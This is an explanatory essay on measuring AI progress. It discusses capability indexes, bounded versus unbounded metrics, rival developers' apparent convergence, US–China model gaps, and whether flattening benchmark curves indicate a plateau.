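| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.5 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because nobody has solved chess. But a rating that levels off could mean that programs are near perfect play, which no program can surpass. Organisers of computer chess tournaments reduce the number of draws by starting games from lopsided positions, with each program playing both sides. The ratings then apply to a somewhat different contest.

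Some leaderboards rate language models by showing users two answers to the same question and having them vote for the better one. These ratings can only reflect differences that voters notice. If two models both write convincing answers, the votes split about evenly, even if one answer contains a mistake that only a specialist would notice.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, found a way to rate models without votes or direct contests. Their method combines the results of many benchmarks and is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the capability index that puts o3 about 20 points above GPT-4o. It assumes that each score follows an S-curve:

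score = σ(α(C − D))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The model's capability |
| D | The benchmark's difficulty |
| α | The slope, or how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as capability rises |
| σ | The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−x)), which turns any number x into one between 0 and 1 |

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers took the known scores of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks and had a computer find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. In this example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2:

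| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (D = 140) | Hard benchmark (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy benchmark barely separates the last two models, and the hard one barely separates the first two. The middle model gets a useful score on both, so the method can place all five on one scale.

Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Those numbers are arbitrary, so ratios between scores mean nothing, as with Elo ratings.

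### What an index point is worth

The assumed S-curve decides how large each gain is. Solving the formula for capability gives:

C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

Equal steps on the index therefore multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal amounts. Another reasonable curve would space the same models differently. Fogelson and colleagues use a formula in which accuracy is about *e*^(−*LT*) and progress means halving the reducible loss *L*. The table compares the two curves for the easy benchmark.

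| Rise in score | Gain on the index | Halvings of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% to 12% | 10 points | 0.9 |
| 12% to 50% | 10 points | 1.6 |
| 50% to 88% | 10 points | 2.4 |
| 88% to 98.2% | 10 points | 2.8 |

If a developer's models made these four gains in four years, its progress would look steady on the index but accelerating when measured in halvings. Using many benchmarks reduces this difference, because most models then score near the middle of some benchmark's range, where the two curves agree more closely.

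More data can't show which scale is right. Epoch could replace every capability C with 2^(C ÷ 10) and redraw the benchmark curves to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but a steady gain of ten points a year would become a yearly doubling. This is an example of Lewis's complaint that AI capability has no true interval scale.

### The current trend on the index

Measured this way, progress sped up after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering.

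| Date | Leading model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 159 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, the leading score would have reached about 168 in November, so Fable 5.2 is well above that trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is only one data point.

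The uncertainty in a score is often larger than the gap between competing models. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. Epoch now also calculates the chance that one model is better than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being better than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being better than Claude Fable 5.1.

A single number also hides differences between fields. When Astra came out, Lee found that it scored 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks but 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer and a mathematician could reasonably disagree about which model was ahead.

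The index can rise only while it includes benchmarks on which the best models still get questions wrong. If a model got every question right, the formula would give it infinite capability, and the data could show only that it was stronger than the hardest benchmark required. Epoch therefore has to keep adding harder tests, just as METR has to keep adding longer tasks.

### Throughput

An insurance company that uses AI to process claims cares about how many it can handle correctly in an hour:

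total work = success rate × speed × number of copies

Speed here means the number of claims that one copy attempts in an hour. If 1,000 copies each attempt three claims an hour and handle 80% correctly, they complete 2,400 claims an hour. Perfect accuracy would raise this to 3,000. Running 10,000 copies at 80% accuracy would raise it to 24,000. Like the formula for solar panels, this one has one bounded factor, accuracy, and two open-ended ones, speed and the number of copies.

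The main limit can be how quickly people can check the results. The 10,000 copies also produce 6,000 wrong results an hour, mixed in with the correct ones. If a person can check ten results an hour, checking all 30,000 takes 3,000 people. A higher success rate might then be worth more than the formula implies, because at 99.9% the company could check only a sample.

Chips have an efficiency ratio of their own, called *hardware utilisation*:

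utilisation = useful operations per second ÷ the most the chips could perform

When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, each chip performed around 400 trillion useful operations a second out of a possible 989 trillion. Utilisation was about 41%, and the cluster performed about 6.5 quintillion operations a second. Perfect utilisation would have made the cluster about 2.4 times as fast, and any further increase would have required more chips or faster ones.

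Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

Utilisation can fall while a company gets more done. If a new chip has twice the peak speed and utilisation drops from 40% to 30%, the chip still performs 50% more useful operations. Operations are also only a rough guide to how much text a model can produce. New chips can increase text output by much more than their peak speed suggests, partly because running a model also involves moving a lot of data in and out of memory. Epoch built a separate index of chip performance for this reason.

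Stewart's (2026) upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Cheap models usually fail more often, so a company can't run that many agents and also get the best success rate. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology.

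The most practical form of this measure is often the price of a finished task, which includes the cost of failed attempts:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If each attempt at a claim costs 10 cents and 80% of attempts succeed, a completed claim costs 12.5 cents on average. On a much harder task, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues report. The price per task can't fall below zero, but the number of tasks completed per $1,000 has no maximum built into its definition.

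### Breadth, discoveries and revenue

*Breadth* is the number of different kinds of work that AI can do. Researchers usually count these from a fixed list, so the measure has a maximum even though it seems open-ended. The US government's classification has 867 detailed occupations, so a count of the occupations that AI can perform cannot exceed 867 and can be restated as a percentage.

A test's list of tasks can also be very short. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether AI could automate the organisation. The answer was "not yet". A model that completes all 11 will have reached the maximum on this test, but Epoch's staff presumably also do work that the test doesn't cover.

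The same newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Researchers can raise the difficulty, which gives models room to improve until they beat the hardest setting.

The number of new discoveries, such as solved math problems, can keep growing even after models finish every existing test. A model that solved all 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős would score 100%, but mathematicians would go on posing new problems, and some of the solutions would suggest more.

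A count of discoveries doesn't show how much they differ in importance. One proof might open up a field while fifty others interest nobody. A count is most useful when the items are similar, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR found that the average record has improved the time by a fairly steady percentage. If each new record cuts the time by 1%, the next hundred would take it from 86 seconds to about 31. The time can never fall below zero, but the definitions of the number of records and the total speed-up set no maximum.

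Counting output can also exaggerate progress. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. About half the solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Anthropic reports that its contributors now add eight times as much code a day as before AI. In another note, Thomas Kwa argues that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, a large gain but far less than eightfold.

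In work that needs judgment, the number of useful results from AI can still be zero. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. One useful design would have mattered more than another percentage point on most benchmarks.

Measuring AI by revenue avoids having to decide which results matter, because customers decide by what they buy. Revenue's definition sets no maximum, though total spending in the economy limits it. But revenue depends on both how much AI people use and its price, so it can fall while use grows. If the price falls by 90% and use grows eightfold, revenue falls by a fifth. Price statistics for lamps and fuel similarly once missed the falling price of light.

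### The measures compared

For open-ended quantities, the last column gives what usually stops the measure from rising or from being informative.

| Measure | Kind | Ceiling or floor | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and consistency | Efficiency ratio | 100%, or less if the answer key has mistakes | Definition and quality of the questions |
| Share of a set of unsolved problems | Efficiency ratio | 100% or an unknown lower value | How many of the problems have solutions |
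| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Efficiency ratio | 100%, or less against a perfect player | Definition and rules of the game |
| Share of occupations or task types | Efficiency ratio | 100% | Length of the list |
| Hardware utilisation | Efficiency ratio | 100% | Peak speed of the chips |
| Entropy ÷ pretraining loss | Efficiency ratio | 100% | Definition, though nobody can measure the entropy exactly |
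| Pretraining loss and perplexity | Bounded metric | Unknown floor | Unpredictability of the text |
| Error rate | Bounded metric | Floor of zero | Definition |
| Price of a finished task | Bounded metric | Floor of zero | Definition, and in practice the cost of chips and electricity |
| Nines and odds of success | Open-ended quantity | None | Number of attempts available for measuring rare failures |
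| Number of steps without an error | Open-ended quantity | None | Length of the test |
| Time horizon | Open-ended quantity | None known | Longest tasks in the test |
| Expenditure horizon | Open-ended quantity | None, but it can cease to exist | Agents that beat people at every budget |
| Elo rating in chess | Open-ended quantity | Unknown rating | Perfect play |
| Rating from users' votes | Open-ended quantity | None | Voters' ability to tell good answers apart |
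| Epoch Capabilities Index | Open-ended quantity | None | Hardest benchmarks in the index |
| Training compute and operations per second | Open-ended quantity | None near present values | Chips, electricity and money |
| Throughput | Open-ended quantity | None near present values | Chips, checking and demand |
| Number of new discoveries | Open-ended quantity | None known | Supply of worthwhile problems and people to check the answers |
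| Revenue | Open-ended quantity | None in the definition | Customers' spending |

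## How a ceiling makes rival models look alike

A ceiling can distort comparisons between developers as well as over time. A developer with little money can seem to catch up with a much richer one because both score near the top of the scale.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two imaginary developers. One always spends $1,000 on training a model, while the other starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods multiply the value of each operation by 2.8. The poorer developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the richer one's about 14-fold.

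They convert compute *C* into pretraining loss with a scaling law:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155)

With $1,000 buying 10²⁰ operations at the start, the formula gives these gaps:

| Year | Richer developer's spending | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 |

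The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the richer developer has already removed most of the avoidable loss. By year 20, it would be spending about as much as the whole world economy produces in a year for a lead of 0.01. No developer will spend that much, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap changes little if spending stops growing after five years.

Measured as a ratio, the gap in year 10 is still about sevenfold. The poorer developer's avoidable loss is about 0.10, and the richer one's is 0.014.

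Gundlach and colleagues also ask how much human text an ideal judge would need to decide, with 95% confidence, which of the two models predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is largest and about 220 in year 20. The models become harder to tell apart, but the judge would still need only about half a page of text.

Their real-world evidence was mixed. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best had been catching up with the best models overall. When they compared models by number of weights instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They were also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, where a model can learn things that human text doesn't contain.

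### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, worked out which metrics make such a gap disappear. They consider metrics that change smoothly with compute and never fall as it grows. Higher values mean better performance, so a loss needs a minus sign.

Suppose two developers start with the same compute, *C*₀. Each year the leader multiplies its effective compute by *b* and the follower by a smaller number *a*, which is still above 1. If *P* is the metric, the gap after *t* years is:

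gap = *P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀)

A metric is *meek* if this gap shrinks to zero for every choice of *a*, *b* and *C*₀. Otherwise it is *mighty*. The gap on a mighty metric can grow, but it can also settle at a constant size.

Their first theorem is that every bounded metric is meek. The proof treats the developers as two walkers on the same path, one faster than the other. The path never goes down and can't rise above a certain height, so it must level off. The slower walker eventually reaches every point the faster one has passed, so both approach the same height and the difference in their heights approaches zero.

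The theorem holds only if both developers are on the same path. If a secret method let the leader's success rate level off at 95% while the follower's levelled off at 70%, the gap would stay at 25 points even though the metric is bounded.

### A leader and a follower

In this invented example, a model's error rate is *C*^(−0.5), where *C* is compute, so a hundred times as much compute cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. Both developers start with a compute of 1. The leader's compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's grows threefold.

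| Year | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Gap in points | Follower's errors for each error by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 42.3% | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 90% | 66.7% | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 99% | 88.9% | 10.1 | 11 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 96.3% | 3.6 | 37 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 99.6% | 0.4 | 412 |

A chart of success rates would show the follower catching up from the second year on, even though the ratio between the error rates would show it falling further behind every year.

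The more useful chart depends on the job. In year 6, either model may be good enough for a single step. But if every step must be right, the leader's model has an even chance of completing 693 steps, while the follower's model has the same chance of completing only 18.

The time lag also grows. In year 4 the follower is where the leader was 2.1 years earlier, and in year 10 the lag is 5.2 years.

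### The boundary for metrics without a ceiling

Some unbounded metrics are meek too, if they rise slowly enough. The boundary is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, or log log *C*. The same leader and follower show why, using base-10 logarithms:

1. After *t* years, the leader has a compute of 10ᵗ and the follower 3ᵗ.
2. Taking the logarithm once gives *t* for the leader and 0.48*t* for the follower. The difference keeps growing, but the leader's number is always 2.1 times the follower's.
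3. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, log 2.1, or 0.32.

The leader is therefore always 0.32 ahead on log log *C*. By the second theorem, an unbounded metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, meaning that *P*(*C*) ÷ log log *C* falls towards zero.

Fogelson and colleagues prove this by plotting the metric against log log *C*. The two developers end up a fixed distance apart on the horizontal axis, so the gap between their scores is roughly that distance times the slope of the curve. The gap therefore vanishes if and only if the slope falls to zero. The theorem covers only metrics whose slope on this plot eventually keeps moving in one direction or stays constant, which excludes curves that alternate forever between flat and steep stretches.

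| Metric | Gap in year 10 | Gap in year 100 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 1 − *C*^(−0.5) | 0.004 | Practically zero | Meek |
| Square root of log log *C* | 0.18 | 0.12 | Meek |
| log log *C* | 0.32 | 0.32 | Mighty |
| log *C* | 5.2 | 52 | Mighty |
| *C*^0.5 | About 100,000 | About 10⁵⁰ | Mighty |

Very few useful metrics without a ceiling grow slowly enough to be meek. On a metric equal to log log *C*, for example, the leader would reach 1 in year 10, 2 in year 100 and 3 in year 1,000. Nines of reliability grow roughly in proportion to log *C*, and studies have found that the time horizon and playing strength in board games grow as powers of *C*, so all three are mighty.

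The classification also depends on what developers increase, so a metric can be mighty for training compute but look meek for thinking time. Fogelson and colleagues note that Elo ratings in some board games level off when a program gets only more thinking time, and that time horizons show sharply diminishing returns from extra compute at the time of use.

### Two pictures from one trend

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the argument with a two-panel figure based on METR's time horizon. The figure starts in March 2023, with two developers both at GPT-4's level. The leader's 50% horizon doubles every seven months. The follower has a fixed budget and improves only through better chips and methods, so it moves along the same curve at 55% of the leader's speed.

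The top panel shows the gap between the two horizons, and the bottom panel shows the gap in the chance of completing tasks of 4 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. Their constants give these values for the start of each year:

| Year | Gap in time horizon | Gap on 1-hour tasks | Gap on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31 minutes | 19 points | 10 points |
| 2028 | 27 hours | 28 points | 47 points |
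| 2030 | 310 hours | 13 points | 32 points |
| 2035 | 121,000 hours | 1 point | 3 points |

For any fixed task length, the gap between the rival models grows, peaks and then disappears, but the gap in the horizon itself keeps growing. The peak is later and higher for longer tasks.

Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates rather than forecasts. The seven-month doubling time is out of date, since it implies a leading horizon of about six hours in September 2026, far below GPT-6 Astra's.

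### Three per cent or nine months

Reports differ widely on how far Chinese AI developers trail American ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

A percentage lead can be nearly meaningless when comparing models. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) says that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The same page lists ratings based on users' votes, with Anthropic at 1,503 points and the Chinese company DeepSeek at 1,424. That 79-point lead means that voters should prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. As a percentage, the lead is 5.5%, but adding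 1,000 to every rating would cut it to 3.3% without changing any predicted vote.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, offers a better comparison. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, school competition maths | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025, school competition maths | 99% | 96% | 3 |
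| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The models look alike on the tests they have nearly solved and very different on the harder ones. Converting the scores to odds shows that gaps in points can be misleading. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about four times DeepSeek's on SMT, where the gap is 3 points, and about four and a half times on PortBench, where the gap is 34. The SMT ratio is very rough, though, because that test has only 58 problems and the gap amounts to about two of them.

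On a combined scale without a ceiling, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek at 800. At that gap, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. The ratio is higher than on single tests partly because a single test averages easy and hard questions together, which makes the two models' odds look more alike.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern two months later. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 98% on SMT and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95%, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

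CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. Stating a gap as time is useful because an order-preserving transformation changes the scores but not the dates on which models reached them. The gap still depends on the choice of tests, and on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, its model seemed only about two months behind.

The eight-month lag is shorter than the fixed-budget argument implies. A follower moving at 55% of the leader's speed since March 2023 would have been about 17 months behind by spring 2026. Real followers don't have fixed budgets, and they can learn from the leaders' products. Epoch AI finds a shorter average lag of four months for the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For hacking and other cyber skills, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months.

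Ceilings don't explain all the apparent convergence. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, measured gaps in Elo points, which have no maximum. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Voters may also have missed some of the remaining differences.

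### How far the theorems reach

The theorems describe where gaps end up, but gaps can take a long time to get there. In the original fixed-budget argument, the gap peaks after about three years, but with an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, it peaks after nine or ten. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that during such a period the world would look much the same as if the metric were mighty.

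The leader's compute may not keep growing exponentially either, because that requires revenue to keep up with costs. They prove that every metric stays in the same class if compute grows only as a power of time, for example as *t*³ for the leader and *t*² for the follower. The proof only relabels the time axis, so gaps close on the same metrics, but later.

In some contests only rank counts. If a government gives a whole contract to whichever model scores highest, a model with 99.99% wins it over one with 99.98%. The definitions don't cover such cases, because the reward depends on several developers' scores and a tiny gain can reverse the result.

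The argument assumes that better methods spread to everyone, and the most serious complication is that a leading company may keep its best ones secret. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the follower still catches up on a bounded metric as long as some shared progress continues. Their reply holds if a secret method is equivalent to more compute, but not if it raises the level at which the leader's curve flattens.

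*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to measure how much developers' secrets matter, using 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It attributed 80 to 90% of performance differences among the best models to training compute. Secrets mattered more for small models, where some developers got the same results with as little as one sixty-first of the compute. The data end before much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning, so the balance between compute and secrets may have changed.

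### Concentration, spread and chip controls

If the capabilities people value most have no ceiling, companies and countries that can keep buying more compute will keep their lead. They could decide who may use the best models and on what terms. If those capabilities do have ceilings, many groups will eventually have models about as good as the best, and a developer that outspends its rivals will get only a temporary advantage. Fogelson and colleagues expect ceilings in some fields but not in others.

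The same distinction affects export controls on advanced chips. Restricting a rival's compute can keep the rival behind permanently if performance has no ceiling, but it only delays the rival if performance has a ceiling and the rival's effective compute keeps growing.

A delay can still be useful. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only a few organisations have the most powerful models, so regulators have few companies to watch and developers can work out safety procedures before such models are widespread. But the window also lets a small group gather power. They also warn that rules based on training compute will miss more models over time, because better methods will eventually produce the same abilities with less compute. American and European rules have focused on models trained with more than 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations, respectively.

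Some dangers depend on a model reaching a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Fogelson and colleagues connect the spread of such abilities to meek metrics, but they can spread even when the metric has no ceiling. A follower whose performance keeps rising without limit also crosses every fixed threshold, however far ahead the leader is by then. In the invented example, if a dangerous task becomes practical at a 99% success rate, the leader reaches that rate in year 4 and the follower in the middle of year 8. Regulators would have a little over four years to prepare, whether they measured the models in percentages or in nines.

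## Arguing from a flat curve to a plateau

A flat curve doesn't establish a plateau by itself. Anyone who argues from one to the other also relies on assumptions that usually go unstated. In full, the argument is:

1. The curve has flattened.
2. Neither the metric's ceiling nor a shortage of hard test questions caused the flattening.
3. Equal steps on the metric stand for equal steps in capability.
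4. The metric reflects every important way in which capability grows.
5. Whatever caused the flattening will last.

Therefore AI capability has stopped improving, or nearly so.

If any of the five is false, capability may still have stopped improving, but the curve doesn't show it.

### Is the line really flat?

The leading score on a test stays the same until a better model comes out, so a daily chart of the best score consists of flat stretches and jumps. Measurement error makes short flat stretches harder to interpret. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, or 3.5 in three months, and a single model's score is uncertain by plus or minus three or four points. Three months without visible progress is therefore normal on this index, though a year without it would be hard to attribute to chance.

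Researchers can check whether a ceiling flattened the curve by giving the same models a harder test. If the models' scores differ on the new test, the old one was saturated. If they tie again, well below the maximum, the case for a real plateau is stronger.

A harder test isn't always available. METR's older task collection, which Fithian reanalysed, has no tasks longer than about 30 hours. Suppose two models have true time horizons of 100 and 300 hours. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, the models complete 77% and 91% of 30-hour tasks. With only ten such tasks, their scores would differ by one or two successes, so a threefold improvement could look like a plateau.

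### Are the steps equal?

Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and Fithian sees no reason why it should rise evenly for tasks longer than those tested. Suppose that beyond one week, each doubling of task length adds three times as much difficulty as before. If models kept improving at the same rate, their time horizon would take 12 months to double instead of four. A chart of time horizons would show a sharp slowdown caused entirely by difficulty rising faster with task length.

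Differences in skill among the people who set the human times could produce a similar bend. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger professionals may have done METR's harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data. If they did, their faster times would make those tasks look too short, and the estimated horizons of the best models would be too low.

### The scaling wall of 2024

In late 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Until then, most of the industry had expected bigger models trained on more data to keep getting better. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known champion of this approach, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". The scientist Gary Marcus had already declared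 in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, that deep learning was hitting a wall.

In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor accepted the reports but thought it was too early to declare scaling over. They listed several reasons why a company might not release a bigger model. Training might have failed for technical reasons, which would not be evidence of a limit. The model might also have been barely better than GPT-4, or the company might still have been trying to improve it.

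They also pointed out that GPT-4 and its rivals had already used most of the readily available data. Further scaling would need new ideas, such as training on the images in YouTube videos instead of only the transcripts. Concluding that scaling was over would require evidence that developers had tried many such ideas and failed. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI similarly told TIME that each tenfold increase in scale requires innovations, but that this doesn't mean progress as a whole will slow.

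Narayanan and colleagues were equally sceptical of the industry's earlier optimism. Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once he ran a start-up with much less capital.

They expected rapid but uneven gains from letting models reason for longer before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and physics, a little better at biology and hardly better at English. They also warned of a limit on one popular method, in which a model keeps trying until a checking program accepts its answer. If the checker is slightly unreliable, performance on many coding tasks peaks after about ten attempts and then declines, because a growing share of the accepted answers are wrong.

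### Ord's three meanings of "scaling"

Much of the 2024 debate ran together three quantities that Toby Ord later separated:

| Quantity | What it measures | Ord's view |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | How far the loss falls when compute increases | May hold exactly as before |
| Growth of compute | How much more compute the leading models use each year | Fell from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold |
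| Value of scaling | How much more useful a model becomes with ten times the compute | Has declined |

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Even if each tenfold increase in compute had kept its full value, slowing from tenfold to threefold growth a year would have roughly halved the yearly benefit, because the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48.

As evidence of the slower growth, Ord notes that almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much training compute. By the rule that a 90-fold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss, doubling it removes only about 10% of that loss. With so little growth in compute, the scaling law predicted a nearly flat loss over that period, so a flat curve is weak evidence of a limit.

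Ord uses "scaling" to mean only adding more chips, so a better way to train a model of the same size counts as a different kind of progress. Ord estimates that scaling now contributes roughly half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4, and points to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute and which OpenAI soon withdrew. A possible reason for the slump is that developers had already trained on all the books and had only less useful text left to add. Ord thinks the slump may be temporary or permanent.

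### What later evidence showed

The reports of late 2024 were probably right that gains from pretraining were slowing. The plateau argument failed because pretraining was not the only important way to improve a model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, before the reports appeared. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its capability index had risen nearly twice as fast from April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% from that October. The leading time horizon rose from 59 minutes in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later.

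The assumption that the cause would last took longer to disprove. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in 2026, so the company's problems with pretraining had been temporary.

Narayanan and colleagues' prediction of uneven progress has held up better. In November 2026, METR reported continued exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check, but models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Someone who cares only about that kind of judgment might reasonably be less impressed by the progress of the past two years.

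### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

People can also predict a plateau from a curve that is still rising, by fitting an S-curve to it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did this with METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their formula was:

time horizon = ceiling × σ(*a* × date + *b*)

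Here σ is again the logistic function. A least-squares fit of the ceiling, *a* and *b* puts the turning point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but put the turning point far in the future.

One important difference is how they measured errors. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues used squared errors in the horizon itself. A curve that gives 4 minutes for a model with a 2-minute horizon is off by a factor of two but adds only 4 to the total squared error, while one that gives 144 minutes instead of 160 is off by 10% and adds 256. The latest few models have the longest horizons, so they largely determine the fit. Their horizons had risen in roughly a straight line, which is also the shape of the middle of an S-curve.

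The typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because the two fits minimised different errors. They also measured the errors on the same models they had used for fitting, so the errors can't show how well either curve predicts results for new models.

They offered a second formula that separates the model's basic ability from its ability to reason:

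time horizon = constant × base × (1 + another constant × reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve, with fitted turning points in November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows roughly exponentially until the last turning point and then levels off. On this view, long exponential growth comes from a series of breakthroughs and ends when they stop. Ge and colleagues didn't try to predict whether another breakthrough would come.

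### What happened next

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the turning point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes that August. A straight line between them gives about 107 minutes for 6 June, so the simple S-curve should level off at twice that, or around three and a half hours.

The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a corrected estimate of about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 hours, is well above the curve's ceiling.

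The two-part formula lasted longer because it agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026, after which it predicted a plateau. By November, METR had measured GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, and Faisal reports that the exponential trend had continued. OpenAI's pretraining had also sped up in 2026, more than a year after the supposed turning point for base models.

A later version of the paper, presented at a machine-learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. But the goal stated in its abstract is still to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and Ge and colleagues make a good case for that.

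### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

In response to S-curve fits, METR argues that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can lead to very different ceilings. Sandberg (2021) had already described this problem in other fields in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, which found that S-curves often fit past data very well but predict poorly unless the data already run from before the turning point to after it.

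The table shows why. All three curves start at 1 and initially double, or nearly double, every period.

| Period | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
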